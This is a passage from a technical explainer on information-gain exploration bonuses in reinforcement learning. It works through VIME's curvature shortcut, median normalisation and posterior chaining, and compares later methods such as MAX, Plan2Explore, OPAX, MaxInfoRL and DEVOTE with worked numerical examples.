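$$g=-\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(s'|s,a;\theta)\big]$$

For the curvature, Houthooft and colleagues keep only the KL term, on the grounds that the log-likelihood is nearly straight by comparison. The KL divergence between two factorised Gaussians is

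$$\frac12\sum_i\left[\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{0,i}^2}-1+2\ln\frac{\sigma_{0,i}}{\sigma_i}+\frac{(\mu_i-\mu_{0,i})^2}{\sigma_{0,i}^2}\right]$$

where the subscript 0 marks the current belief. Differentiating twice at the current belief gives the curvature for each mean and each $\rho$:

$$H_{\mu_i}=\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad H_{\rho_i}=\frac{2}{\sigma_i^2}\left(\frac{e^{\rho_i}}{1+e^{\rho_i}}\right)^2$$

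All the mixed second derivatives are zero, so the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian $H$, has entries only on its diagonal. For a small change $\Delta$ in the parameters, the expression is then approximately a constant plus $g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, which is lowest at $\Delta=-H^{-1}g$. VIME takes a fraction $\lambda$ of this step. Near $\phi_0$ the KL divergence is half the curvature times the square of the distance moved, so

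$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12(\lambda\Delta)^\top H(\lambda\Delta)=\tfrac12\lambda^2\,g^\top H^{-1}g=\tfrac12\lambda^2\sum_i\frac{g_i^2}{H_i}$$

Once the program has the gradient, it needs only one division per parameter. A NeurIPS reviewer suspected that using the Hessian might be a good idea only when it is diagonal. The computation required otherwise supports this, because if the weights were correlated, the calculation for the Walker2D means alone would involve a matrix of about 52 million entries for every transition.

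Houthooft and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, which makes every bonus 10,000 times smaller than it would be for the full step. With the shortcut formula, this choice doesn't affect the final reward, because step 4 divides the bonus by a typical value that contains the same factor $\lambda^2$.

### The bonus for a single weight

For the mean of one weight, the inverse curvature is $\sigma^2$, and the bonus is $\tfrac12\lambda^2g^2\sigma^2$. With a gradient of 2 and $\lambda=0.01$, the result depends on how sure the agent already is:

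$$\sigma=0.5:\quad \tfrac12\times0.0001\times4\times0.25=5\times10^{-5}$$

$$\sigma=0.05:\quad \tfrac12\times0.0001\times4\times0.0025=5\times10^{-7}$$

The new transition produces a gradient of the same size for the weight in both cases, but the bonus is 100 times smaller in the second. The gradient in the second case would have to be 20 for the two bonuses to be equal.

This behaviour is correct if $\sigma$ is accurate, because one more observation should barely change a well-supported belief. But the formula doesn't check whether $\sigma$ is accurate, so the bonus is only as reliable as the model's variance estimates. Normalisation removes an error shared by all the standard deviations, but if only some are too small, the agent neglects whatever depends on those weights. A robot whose model is wrongly confident about how it moves on a slope would receive little bonus for investigating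 the stairs.

Houthooft and colleagues demonstrate the intended behaviour on a toy problem of fitting a curve with one input. The network's sampled predictions agree where it has training data and spread out elsewhere. Just before training iteration 10,000, the researchers add points from outside the original range. The KL divergence jumps, then falls as the network fits the new points. The bonus therefore rises with novelty, as it should, but a one-dimensional example cannot establish whether its size is right for a walking robot.

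The shortcut can be checked exactly in a model with a single weight. Suppose the agent observes the weight directly, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The exact expected information gain is then $\tfrac12\ln(1+\sigma^2)$, while the shortcut formula with the full step ($\lambda=1$), averaged over the outcomes the agent expects, gives $\tfrac12\sigma^2+\tfrac34\sigma^4$.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Exact expected gain (nats) | Shortcut (nats) |
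|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0051 |
| 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.172 |
| 1 | 0.347 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 65.3 |

The shortcut is accurate when the agent is already fairly certain, but it gives far too large a bonus when the agent is not, because it ignores the curvature of the log-likelihood, which keeps an uncertain belief from overshooting the observation. In this example the order of the bonuses is still correct, so the agent would prefer the same places, but their proportions are wrong. The bonus at $\sigma=3$ should be about 230 times the bonus at $\sigma=0.1$, but the shortcut makes it nearly 13,000 times as large. In a new environment, a few very unfamiliar transitions could therefore dominate the reward.

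### Settings

The appendix to Houthooft and colleagues' paper gives most of the settings, which depend on the type of task. The classic control tasks are MountainCar and three tasks with poles or pendulums. The locomotion tasks are Walker2D and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In SwimmerGather, a swimming robot collects some objects and avoids others.

| Setting | Classic control | Locomotion | SwimmerGather |
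|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of the dynamics model | 1 of 32 units | 2 of 64 units | 1 of 32 units |
| Environment steps per epoch | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Replay pool size | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Training steps for the model per epoch | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |

On every task, the hidden units are rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the output layer is linear. The program draws 10 weight samples to estimate each expectation. It trains with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 10 transitions per training step. A run lasts at most 500 steps. Except on SwimmerGather, the pool must hold at least 500 transitions. The policy is a separate network with one layer of 32 tanh units for the classic tasks and two layers of 64 and 32 tanh units for locomotion.

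The prior is also a factorised Gaussian. Its means are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and the appendix fixes $\rho$ at $\ln(1+e^{0.5})$. Taken literally, this gives each weight a prior standard deviation of about 1.29. However, the expression looks like the formula for $\sigma$ itself, so the intended standard deviation may be 0.97. Anyone reproducing the work can check the code to see which value it uses.

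These numbers also determine how much the model trains on each transition. Each epoch, it takes 500 training steps on 10 transitions each, so it makes 5,000 draws from the pool, as many as the agent adds. Once the pool is full, a transition stays in it for 20 epochs, and the model draws it once on average in that time. Because the draws are random, the model never trains on about 37% of transitions before they leave the pool. SwimmerGather has the same ratios at ten times the scale.

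The appendix omits some settings that affect the bonus directly: the value of $\eta$ for each task, the number of past trajectories used for normalisation, and the variance of the noise in the model's predictions. It also omits how strongly the prior counts in each small batch. $L$ has one KL term for the whole data set, so applying that term at full strength to every batch of 10 would hold the weights close to the prior. The standard solution, which Blundell and colleagues describe, is to divide the KL term among the batches so that it counts once in total.

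The original code is the remaining source for these details, though OpenAI has archived it and no longer updates it. It requires the reinforcement learning library rllab and version 1.31 of the MuJoCo physics simulator. The instructions include a command for running SwimmerGather.

### Dividing by a running median

In the single-weight example, the bonus fell by a factor of 100 as the agent learned, so no fixed $\eta$ would suit both the beginning and the end of training. Houthooft and colleagues therefore compute the median KL divergence for each of a fixed number of past trajectories, average these medians, and divide every new KL divergence by the result. They chose the median because a few extreme values hardly affect it.

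Other methods have the same difficulty. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), which rewards an agent for prediction errors, notes that the scale of such a bonus varies greatly between environments and over time. It therefore divides the bonus by a running standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, the totals that the agent collects in bonuses. *RLeXplore* (2024) tested several intrinsic rewards and found that, for almost all of them and in every environment, agents failed to explore without some form of normalisation. In the video game Super Mario Bros., rescaling between the minimum and maximum was more robust than dividing by a running standard deviation. Two NeurIPS reviewers had asked Houthooft and colleagues whether normalisation was needed at all. The *RLeXplore* results answer that question, but they do not show that the median in particular is needed.

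One of the two reviewers also had a more fundamental objection. Once the model has converged, every KL divergence is tiny, and so is the median used to normalise it. The reviewer argued that the bonus is then at best 1 everywhere, which has no effect on the agent's choices, and at worst a ratio of two numbers close to zero, which makes the reward very noisy.

The published paper argues that comparing relative values achieves the same effect, because the variance of the KL divergence converges to zero once the model is fully learned. But shrinking variance doesn't guarantee that the differences between bonuses fade after normalization. Bonuses of 0.004, 0.005 and 0.006 become 0.8, 1 and 1.2 after division by their median, and the results would be the same if all three bonuses were a thousand times smaller. The differences fade only if the bonuses also become more alike in proportion to their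 size.

In a noisy environment, the normalised bonus may not shrink as the agent learns. After long training, when only random noise is left in the single-weight model's prediction errors, the bonus is proportional to the square of a normally distributed error. The median of such squares is 0.455 times their mean, so the bonus divided by its median averages about 2.2, with a standard deviation of 3.1, no matter how much the agent has learned. With 20 independent sources of noise of equal size, much of this variation averages out, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.33. A simulator without randomness has no such noise, although imperfections in the model could have a similar effect.

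Even a constant bonus is harmless only if all runs last equally long. Our robot gets a reward of 1 at the door, where the run ends. With $\eta=0.01$ and a normalised bonus of 1 per step, it could earn the same amount by wandering for another 100 steps (ignoring discounting). Caron and colleagues proved that information-gain bonuses converge to zero, but this does not rule out the problem because their proof concerns the bonus before normalisation.

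VIME divides each bonus by a median taken over recent trajectories only, so the large bonuses from early training stop affecting the scale. A designer could make later bonuses smaller by reducing $\eta$ during training, or by dividing by an average that still includes the large early values.

### Chaining approximate posteriors

The same reviewer asked whether "posterior chaining" caused problems, since the formula for $\phi'$ starts from an approximate posterior and adds a single transition. Exact Bayesian updates produce the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or one item at a time. Approximate updates lose this property because the errors in each update carry over to the next.

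The robot example shows how the errors arise. Let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts by which the left and right wheels are stronger than the designer assumed, with true values $a=1$ and $b=0$. The robot starts with independent standard normal beliefs about both. Driving forward with both wheels measures $a+b$, and running the wheels in opposite directions measures $a-b$, each with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Suppose both readings are exactly 1.

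The first reading gives the robot a precise estimate of the sum but no information about how it divides between the wheels. The exact posterior is a narrow ridge along which $a$ and $b$ trade off, and each has a standard deviation of 0.71. The best factorised Gaussian has to fit inside the ridge, so it gives each a standard deviation of only 0.10. Updating this approximation with the second reading gives $a=0.83$ and $b=0.17$, each with a standard deviation of 0.07. Both estimates are more than two standard deviations from the truth. Fitting both readings together from the original prior gives $a=0.995$ and $b=0$, also with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the stated uncertainty doesn't show which answer came from chaining.

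The same approximation also distorts estimates of information gain. After the first reading, repeating it would have an expected gain of 0.35 nats, while measuring the difference for the first time would have an expected gain of 2.65 nats. Under the factorised belief, both tests have an expected gain of 0.55 nats, so the agent has no reason to prefer the more informative one.

Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, derives exactly what such an update leaves out. An approximate posterior stores each past observation as a simplified stand-in, which is accurate only near the current belief. When new data move the belief, the stand-ins should change too. The full update is

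$$q_{t+1}=\arg\min_q\Big[\mathbb{E}_q[\ell_{t+1}]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,q_t]+\sum_{i=0}^{t}\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ell_i-\hat\ell_{i|t}\big]\Big]$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on observation $i$ (its negative log-likelihood), $\hat\ell_{i|t}$ is its stand-in at time $t$, and $i=0$ stands for the prior. VIME's formula for $\phi'$ consists of the first two terms. The sum is the correction, and it disappears for a linear model with squared error if $q$ can represent correlations, as in the wheel example. A neural network is not linear, so some correction generally remains. Khan also extends Lindley's information gain to approximate posteriors, and finds that the divergence between successive ones includes a contribution from the correction. VIME's bonus omits it.

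The errors can accumulate over many updates. In *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*, Melo, Abate and Gal (2024) study networks that learn a series of tasks. Standard chaining updates the network each time from the latest approximate posterior. Their method ties each new posterior to several earlier ones, so a single bad approximation has less influence. With three earlier posteriors, for instance, each has a third of the weight. The method also retrains on data from recent tasks. After a series of image-recognition tasks, its average accuracy was about 90%, considerably better than that of standard chaining. Adding stored examples to standard chaining helped only slightly, which suggests that using several posteriors accounted for much of the gain.

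VIME largely avoids this accumulation because it discards $\phi'$ after computing each bonus, so each bonus involves one approximate update and the next does not build on it. VIME retrains the model using the original prior and a mix of old and new transitions, which is equivalent to fitting both wheel readings together. Houthooft and colleagues use the replay pool to break up the strong correlation between successive steps and to reduce the effect of compounding approximation errors. Khan likewise recommends replaying past examples, which takes less computation than using a more flexible posterior.

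On most tasks, the pool holds only the last 20 epochs of data. Once the agent has stayed away from a place for longer than that, no training data keeps the model accurate about it. If the model's predictions for a distant corner of the room drift, the robot could return there and collect a bonus for relearning the same thing.

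## What VIME achieved and what later methods replaced

Despite its approximations, VIME solved simulated tasks that agents exploring through random noise almost never solved. Most later methods still reward information but replace the Bayesian neural network with something that needs less computation or is better understood. Many also have the agent plan ahead, so that it can look for information instead of coming across it by chance.

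### The 2016 experiments

Houthooft and colleagues took their tasks from rllab's suite of simulated control problems and made the rewards sparse in three of them. In MountainCar, the agent earned a reward of 1 when the car escaped the valley on the right side. In CartPoleSwingup, it had to swing a pole to within about 37 degrees of upright, and in HalfCheetah, the running robot had to move more than five units forward.

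The VIME experiments used TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which limits how much the policy can change in one update, to train the policies. Each method was run with 10 random seeds, and the plots show the median return and the interquartile range. The return excluded the information bonus, so an agent could not score well just by exploring.

For comparison, one agent explored only through Gaussian noise on its actions, and another earned a bonus for the Bayesian network's prediction errors. The noisy agent almost never reached the goal in any of the three tasks, and the prediction-error agent also did badly. VIME reached the goal in most cases. On MountainCar, the noisy agent visited states that formed a compact ball, while VIME covered a much wider range.

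VIME's information-gain bonus and the prediction-error bonus used the same kind of network, so having a dynamics model does not by itself explain VIME's success. But Houthooft and colleagues added no randomness to the test environments and therefore did not test VIME where information gain should have its clearest advantage over prediction error.

SwimmerGather was a harder task, in which a two-link robot must collect apples and avoid bombs, detecting both with a laser scanner. The robot cannot reach an apple until it has learned to swim, and it earns no reward for swimming. In an earlier benchmark, no algorithm had made any progress on the task with random exploration. VIME's agent learned coordinated swimming movements, and Houthooft and colleagues called its results promising. They reported only the average return, which does not show how many bombs the robot hit while learning.

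The VIME paper also tests the method on tasks with more helpful rewards, and pairs it with two other learning algorithms, REINFORCE and ERWR, which often settle too early on a mediocre policy. VIME usually sped up learning, and it helped both algorithms avoid poor solutions on DoublePendulum and MountainCar. It was unnecessary on CartPole, where an agent that only follows the reward finds the best policy. Adding random noise to the rewards did not help, so VIME's benefit did not come merely from making the rewards noisier. The test of different values of $\eta$ on MountainCar covered only the first few rounds of training, so it does not show how $\eta$ affects the final policy.

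### A simpler rival

*#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016), co-written by all six VIME researchers, tested a much simpler method on four of the same tasks. The method goes back to counting visits, but groups similar states so that the counts are informative even in a continuous space.

The grouping uses SimHash. The program draws 32 random directions and records whether the state vector points along or against each one. States with the same 32 results share a counter. Two state vectors one degree apart share a counter with a probability of about 84%. At 30 degrees apart, the probability is 0.3%. The agent earns a bonus of $0.01/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the current count. This method needs no dynamics model or posterior.

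With TRPO and five random seeds, this method reached the goal in all four tasks using a table of counts instead of VIME's Bayesian neural network. It did worse than VIME on HalfCheetah, about as well on MountainCar, and better on SwimmerGather, the hardest task. VIME's results show that an agent benefits from seeking out unfamiliar situations, but this comparison leaves it unclear how much measuring information gain helps.

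Counting works only if the hash groups states in a useful way. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Tang and colleagues' agent scored 0 when it hashed raw pixels and 238 when it hashed hand-designed image features. An earlier method, which derived its counts from a learned density model and used a different learning algorithm, had scored 3,439.

### Ensembles instead of a Bayesian network

VIME can reward a discovery only after the agent has made it. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, call this reactive exploration. The agent finds something new by accident, learns to return to it, and has to unlearn that behavior once it is no longer new. Their method, MAX, estimates in advance how much the agent would learn from an action.

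MAX trains several separate dynamics models, each on a different subset of the agent's experience, and treats them as samples from the posterior. Where there is plenty of data, the models should make similar predictions. Elsewhere they tend to disagree, although they can also share the same mistake. With $N$ models, the reward for an action is

$$u(s,a)=H\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N p_i(s'|s,a)\Big]-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H\big[p_i(s'|s,a)\big]$$

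This is the expected information gain derived earlier, averaged over $N$ models instead of the posterior. Suppose our robot has two models of the dark patch. One predicts a 90% chance of a tilt, as on stairs, and the other predicts 20%, as on carpet. The average prediction is 55%, which has an entropy of 0.99 bits. The separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.60 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.40 bits. If both models predicted 50%, the outcome would be even harder to predict, but the reward would be zero because the models agree.

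For continuous states, each model predicts a Gaussian. The entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no exact formula, so MAX uses the Rényi entropy, a related quantity that can be computed exactly.

MAX plans by using the ensemble as a simulator in which the only reward is $u$. It picks one of the models at random for each simulated step and trains a policy on the simulated experience before the agent acts. This lets the agent head for a place it has never visited when the models' predictions about that place differ.

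Shyam and colleagues first tested MAX on a chain of 50 states in which the left and right actions were swapped in about half the states. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two reactive methods had tried only 40% after 60 episodes. The comparison favoured MAX, because the other agents were also trying to earn the task reward, which MAX ignored. When the researchers made the state at one end random, MAX explored more slowly but did not get stuck.

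A test in a U-shaped maze shows the effect of planning more clearly. A simulated four-legged robot using MAX reached the far end within 40 episodes (12,000 steps). In the same time, a robot with the same disagreement reward but no planning got only about halfway. However, none of the methods learned models good enough to plan tasks in the maze afterwards, partly because errors build up over long predictions.

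Like the planners described earlier, MAX holds the agent's belief fixed while it plans. In the chain, this led the agent to plan loops between pairs of uncertain states when it could have visited many different ones.

Ensembles also take a lot of computation. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) compared MAX with a rival curiosity method and found that MAX did better with ensembles of 16 or more models but clearly worse with small ones. A vision model for a robot can fill a whole graphics processor, so an ensemble of 32 might need 32 processors.

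Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) presented in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, avoids most of this cost. It has one large latent dynamics model, which compresses camera images of 64 by 64 pixels and predicts how the compressed representation will change. The ensemble consists of just five small networks, each of which predicts the features of the next image. The reward is the variance of their predictions $\mu_k$ around the average $\bar\mu$:

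$$D(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2$$

Sekar and colleagues derive this reward from information gain, which is total uncertainty minus its aleatoric part. Each small network predicts a Gaussian with the same fixed variance, so the aleatoric part is the same for every action and doesn't affect the choice. The total uncertainty is largest where the five predictions are furthest apart. It has no convenient formula, so Plan2Explore uses the variance of the five predictions instead. In a noisy environment, all five networks eventually learn to predict the average outcome, so the reward fades even though individual outcomes stay unpredictable.

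Plan2Explore trains its exploration policy entirely on rollouts that its latent model predicts. In the experiments, the agent explored for a million steps without task reward, then received a reward function and trained a policy for it inside its model. Across 20 control tasks with three random seeds each, Plan2Explore outperformed earlier methods that explore without rewards, including a version of MAX adapted to images. It came close to the performance of Dreamer, an agent that received the task reward throughout training.

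Researchers now use world models to guide other kinds of data collection. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a world model provides an additional curiosity signal that directs a robot towards experiences useful for training its vision system.

### OPAX and a guarantee of learning

Ensemble variance does not account for how noisy an observation will be. Suppose our robot's estimate of how far a new manoeuvre will carry it on average has a standard deviation of 3 cm. The robot learns a lot from one attempt if the noise in each attempt is 1 cm, but much less if it is 10 cm.

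OPAX, by Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, uses a reward that includes the noise. The information from a trajectory of $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac12\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_{j}\ln\left(1+\frac{\sigma_j^2(s_t,a_t)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_j^2(s_t,a_t)$ is the epistemic variance for dimension $j$ of the next state, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise.

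For a single measurement, the formula follows from the entropy of a Gaussian with variance $v$, which is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e v)$. Before the measurement, the variance of the outcome is $\sigma_j^2+\sigma^2$. If the robot knew its dynamics perfectly, only the noise variance $\sigma^2$ would remain. Subtracting the two entropies gives

$$\tfrac12\ln\big(2\pi e(\sigma_j^2+\sigma^2)\big)-\tfrac12\ln\big(2\pi e\,\sigma^2\big)=\tfrac12\ln\left(1+\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

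The table compares this with the epistemic variance, the kind of quantity that Plan2Explore uses as its reward.

| Epistemic standard deviation | Noise standard deviation | Epistemic variance (cm²) | Expected information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 1 cm | 1 | 0.35 |
| 3 cm | 1 cm | 9 | 1.15 |
| 3 cm | 3 cm | 9 | 0.35 |
| 10 cm | 1 cm | 100 | 2.31 |

With 1 cm of noise, increasing the epistemic standard deviation from 3 cm to 10 cm multiplies the epistemic variance by about 11 but only doubles the information gain. An agent that adds variance to its task reward may therefore give far too much weight to a few very unfamiliar places.

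The sum over a whole trajectory is an upper bound on the information gain because it counts overlapping information more than once. If the robot measures the same quantity twice, with 1 cm of epistemic uncertainty and 1 cm of noise, the sum is $2\times0.35\approx0.69$ nats, while the true gain is $\tfrac12\ln 3\approx0.55$ nats. OPAX's objective drops the factor of one half, which does not affect which trajectory scores highest.

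To plan a trajectory, the agent needs a dynamics model, but the model is what it is trying to learn. OPAX deals with this by being optimistic. At each imagined step, the planner can choose any next state within the model's confidence interval:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\mu(\hat s_t,a_t)+\beta\,\sigma(\hat s_t,a_t)\,h_t+w_t,\qquad h_t\in[-1,1]^{d}$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted mean, $\sigma$ the epistemic standard deviation, $\beta$ the width of the interval, $w_t$ the noise and $d$ the number of state dimensions. The planner picks $h_t$ along with the actions, so it plans for the most informative plausible future, while ActSafe's safety check uses the worst case.

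The theory behind OPAX covers Gaussian processes, which predict a mean and a standard deviation for every input using exact formulas. A function called the kernel specifies how strongly an observation at one input affects the prediction at another. Sukhija and colleagues assume that the true dynamics are smooth in the sense the kernel defines, with a known limit on their complexity, and that the noise is Gaussian with constant variance. After $N$ episodes, they prove that with high probability

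$$\max_\pi\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\max_{t}\sum_j\tfrac12\sigma_{N,j}^2(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le O\left(\beta_N T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_N}{N}}\right)$$

The left side is the greatest uncertainty any policy could still expect to encounter. On the right, $\gamma_N$ is the most information that $N$ episodes could provide. For common smooth kernels, $\gamma_N$ grows slowly enough that the bound goes to zero as $N$ increases. If $\beta_N$ and $\gamma_N$ stayed constant, halving the bound would take four times as many episodes, and keeping it the same with episodes twice as long would take eight times as many.

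For these kernels, the agent eventually learns the dynamics everywhere it can reach within an episode. For our robot, that includes the stairs, because OPAX has no safety constraint. The guarantee is much weaker for other kinds of noise, where the bound contains $\beta_N^T$ and can grow exponentially with episode length.

Most of the experiments used ensembles, which this guarantee does not cover. The models that OPAX learned worked well on later tasks, but so did those from simpler planners with the same reward. On a pendulum, all the planners reduced uncertainty well with Gaussian processes, and OPAX was only slightly ahead with ensembles. In a simulation of a robot arm and four blocks, with 58 state dimensions, OPAX matched the best existing methods. The experiments therefore support the reward more strongly than they support the optimistic planner.

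### Planning with a bonus that fades

Caron and colleagues combine planning with the task reward and study how quickly an information bonus disappears. Their proof that it disappears assumes that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise. It also assumes that the prior gives some probability to models arbitrarily close to the truth, and that the data can distinguish the truth from models further away.

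Under these conditions, the total posterior probability of models more than any fixed distance from the true one goes to zero. New observations then barely change the agent's belief, so the information gain also goes to zero. As a result, each policy's value with the bonus included converges to its value for the original task.

The speed depends on the problem. For a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel, the bonus falls with the number of observations $n$ at the rate

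$$n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $\alpha$ measures the smoothness of the true dynamics. With $d=2$ and $\alpha=2$, the exponent is $-1/3$, and halving the bonus takes 8 times as much data. For the 26 state and action dimensions of Walker2D, with the same smoothness, the exponent would be $-1/15$. Halving the bonus would then take about 33,000 times as much data. The rate assumes random sampling, and Caron and colleagues note that an agent that chooses its observations can sometimes do better. Even so, a proof that the bonus eventually vanishes does not mean that it will become small during a practical training run.

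The PTS-BE (Predictive Trajectory Sampling with Bayesian Exploration) algorithm predicts several rollouts from the current state, adds the expected information gain to the predicted task reward at each step, and trains the policy on these rollouts. The dynamics model can be an ensemble, a Gaussian process or another Bayesian model.

Caron and colleagues tested PTS-BE on a version of MountainCar with random noise, using 10 predicted rollouts of 100 steps each. Within 1,000 real steps, it solved the task in 17 of 20 runs when the noise was constant and 18 of 20 when it varied between states. When they rewarded total predictive uncertainty instead of information gain, the same planner succeeded in only 10 runs with constant noise and 8 with varying noise. Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty therefore made a large difference on this task. VIME's experiments had not tested the effect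 of this separation.

Planning also mattered. With constant noise, an agent that received the information bonus but did not plan had an average return of −1,000, the same as a random policy, while PTS-BE averaged −425. This shows that planning can greatly reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs. The result is consistent with VIME's success on MountainCar, because VIME collects 5,000 steps before its first policy update.

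PTS-BE also beat an agent with VIME's bonus on a chain of 50 states. Gaussian processes did only slightly better than ensembles there, so ensembles, an approximation that needs less computation, were good enough to direct exploration. In several mazes, planning and the information bonus each brought little improvement without the other. In the two mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, only PTS-BE reached the goal, although the agents also had a detailed reward to help them learn to walk.

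PTS-BE requires more computation because it has to maintain a dynamics model and generate rollouts from it. Caron and colleagues recommend it when real interactions are hard to collect, and simpler methods when data are easy to collect.

### Adding information to an existing algorithm

Like VIME, *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) uses its dynamics model only to calculate a bonus, not to plan, and leaves the policy to a standard learning algorithm. It replaces VIME's Bayesian neural network with an ensemble that predicts both the next state and the reward, and calculates the bonus with the same logarithmic formula as OPAX.

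Many standard algorithms already encourage an agent to vary its actions. In Boltzmann exploration, the agent chooses an action with a probability that rises with $Q(s,a)$, the total reward it expects to follow. MaxInfoRL adds the expected information gain $I(s,a)$:

$$\pi(a|s)\propto\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}+I(s,a)\right)$$

The temperature $\alpha$ controls how much the agent explores. Suppose two manoeuvres have the same expected reward, but our robot would learn 1.15 nats from one and almost nothing from the other. Ordinary Boltzmann exploration picks each manoeuvre 50% of the time, but with the information term, the robot picks the more informative one about 76% of the time.

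The combined objective also has a simple interpretation. The usual reward for varied actions is the entropy of the policy. Adding the information gain turns it, apart from a constant for the noise, into the joint entropy of the action and its outcome:

$$H(a|s)+I(s';f|s,a)=H(s',a|s)-H(w)$$

where $f$ is the unknown dynamics, $s'$ stands for the next state and reward together, and $w$ is the noise. The agent therefore aims for varied results as well as varied actions, and noise of constant size does not affect its choice.

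In practice, the two bonuses have very different sizes, so MaxInfoRL gives each its own weight and tunes the weights automatically. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a value like VIME's $\eta$ by hand. Sukhija and colleagues tested MaxInfoRL with several learning algorithms and five random seeds, including on tasks where a simulated humanoid had to stand, walk and run using images. They report that it performed best across all the tasks and baselines they tried.

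Their theoretical result is narrower. It shows that the average loss from not choosing the best action goes to zero, but only for bandit problems, in which actions do not change the state. It therefore does not cover cases such as a robot that drives down the stairs and may not be able to return.

### Uncertainty about future reward

An agent can perform a task well without understanding its environment completely. If our robot already knows that one end of the room leads nowhere useful, learning exactly how its wheels slip there wastes time. The agent can instead explore where it is unsure about its value function, which gives the total reward it can expect after each action.

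In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) studied why neural networks often do this badly. Their networks represent uncertainty by adding a fixed random function $g$ to a trainable function. Each of several versions of $g$ gives a different prediction. Training makes the trainable part cancel $g$ on familiar data, so the predictions agree there and should stay spread out elsewhere.

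The first problem was that the usual random networks vary too little between groups of data points. Cancelling $g$ at the data then also cancels it in the gaps, so the network becomes too confident there. Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced these networks with random waves whose typical wavelength the designer can set, which kept the uncertainty high between the groups.

Another problem arose when the network learned to predict future reward. A value function learns partly from its own estimate for the next state, and the random function enters that calculation too. The trainable part then behaves as if the reward were

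$$\tilde r=r+\gamma g(s',a')-g(s,a)$$

The difference between the two random values acts as noise in the reward. To keep the signals apart, their algorithm, DEVOTE, uses one network $b$ for the ordinary value and another, $c$, that learns only to cancel $g$ on the states and actions the agent has tried. The remainder $|c+g|$ measures novelty. A further network $v$ estimates how much novelty the agent can reach later, so the exploration policy maximises

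$$b(s,a)+\beta\big(v(s,a)+|c(s,a)+g(s,a)|\big)$$

averaged over the versions of $g$. This lets the agent pass through familiar places to reach unfamiliar ones without predicting the route with a dynamics model.

Finally, the networks gradually lost their ability to learn as the most novel places kept changing. DEVOTE counters this by periodically mixing new random weights into the exploration policy and the network that predicts future novelty. In a U-shaped maze, stronger mixing substantially increased the area the agent explored. Without mixing, more and more units became inactive, and exploration eventually stalled.

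Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DEVOTE with four alternatives, including SOMBRL, whose bonus comes from uncertainty in a learned dynamics model. With no task reward, DEVOTE explored more than all four in a spiral maze and with a simulated running robot, and matched the best of them on a grid task. It also earned the highest returns in two harder tasks, a four-legged robot in a maze and an arm picking up and placing an object. Each result is an average over five random seeds.

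These results suggest that a good exploration bonus does not have to measure information about the environment's dynamics. However, DEVOTE's novelty score is not an information gain, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues do not prove that its uncertainty estimates are calibrated. DEVOTE also has no dynamics model, so it cannot make the predictions that ActSafe uses to reject policies that might be unsafe.

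## When rewarding information produces poor exploration

An agent that seeks information can explore badly because its estimate of the information is wrong or because the information isn't worth having. A better dynamics model can fix only the first problem.

### Learning what does not matter

A NeurIPS reviewer of Houthooft and colleagues' paper asked why an agent should maximise information when it could maximise expected reward. In the reviewer's example, one action gives a reward of exactly 10 and another gives an uncertain reward that is never more than 9. The agent can't learn anything that would make the uncertain action the better choice, but a curious agent tries it anyway.

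Suppose the uncertain action always gives the same reward, and the agent thinks 4 and 9 are equally likely. One try reveals the reward, for an information gain of 0.69 nats. The agent loses 3.5 points on average by trying it, so an agent looking one step ahead does so whenever $\eta$ is above about 5. The bonus then drops to zero, so one pointless option does little damage, but an environment can contain any number of them. With a thousand and $\eta=6$, the agent loses about 3,500 points before it settles on the action it should have taken from the start.

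The estimate of 0.69 nats is exact here, so the problem is the objective. VIME's model predicts only states, so VIME would give the agent a bonus for learning about the payment only if the payment appeared in the state, for example as a number on a screen. MaxInfoRL's model also predicts rewards, so MaxInfoRL would give the bonus even if the payment didn't appear in the state.

The reviewer's alternative was Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which the agent plans over its future beliefs and needs no bonus. An observation then has value only if it could improve a later choice. For example, trying an action that gives either 7 every time or 12 every time reveals one bit, as does trying the 4-or-9 action, so both earn the same information bonus. With two choices left, trying the 7-or-12 action gives 9.5 on average, and the agent can then take the better of that action and the sure 10, which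 averages 11. The total of 20.5 beats the 20 from taking the sure 10 twice. The same calculation gives 16.5 for the 4-or-9 action, so a Bayesian agent never tries it.

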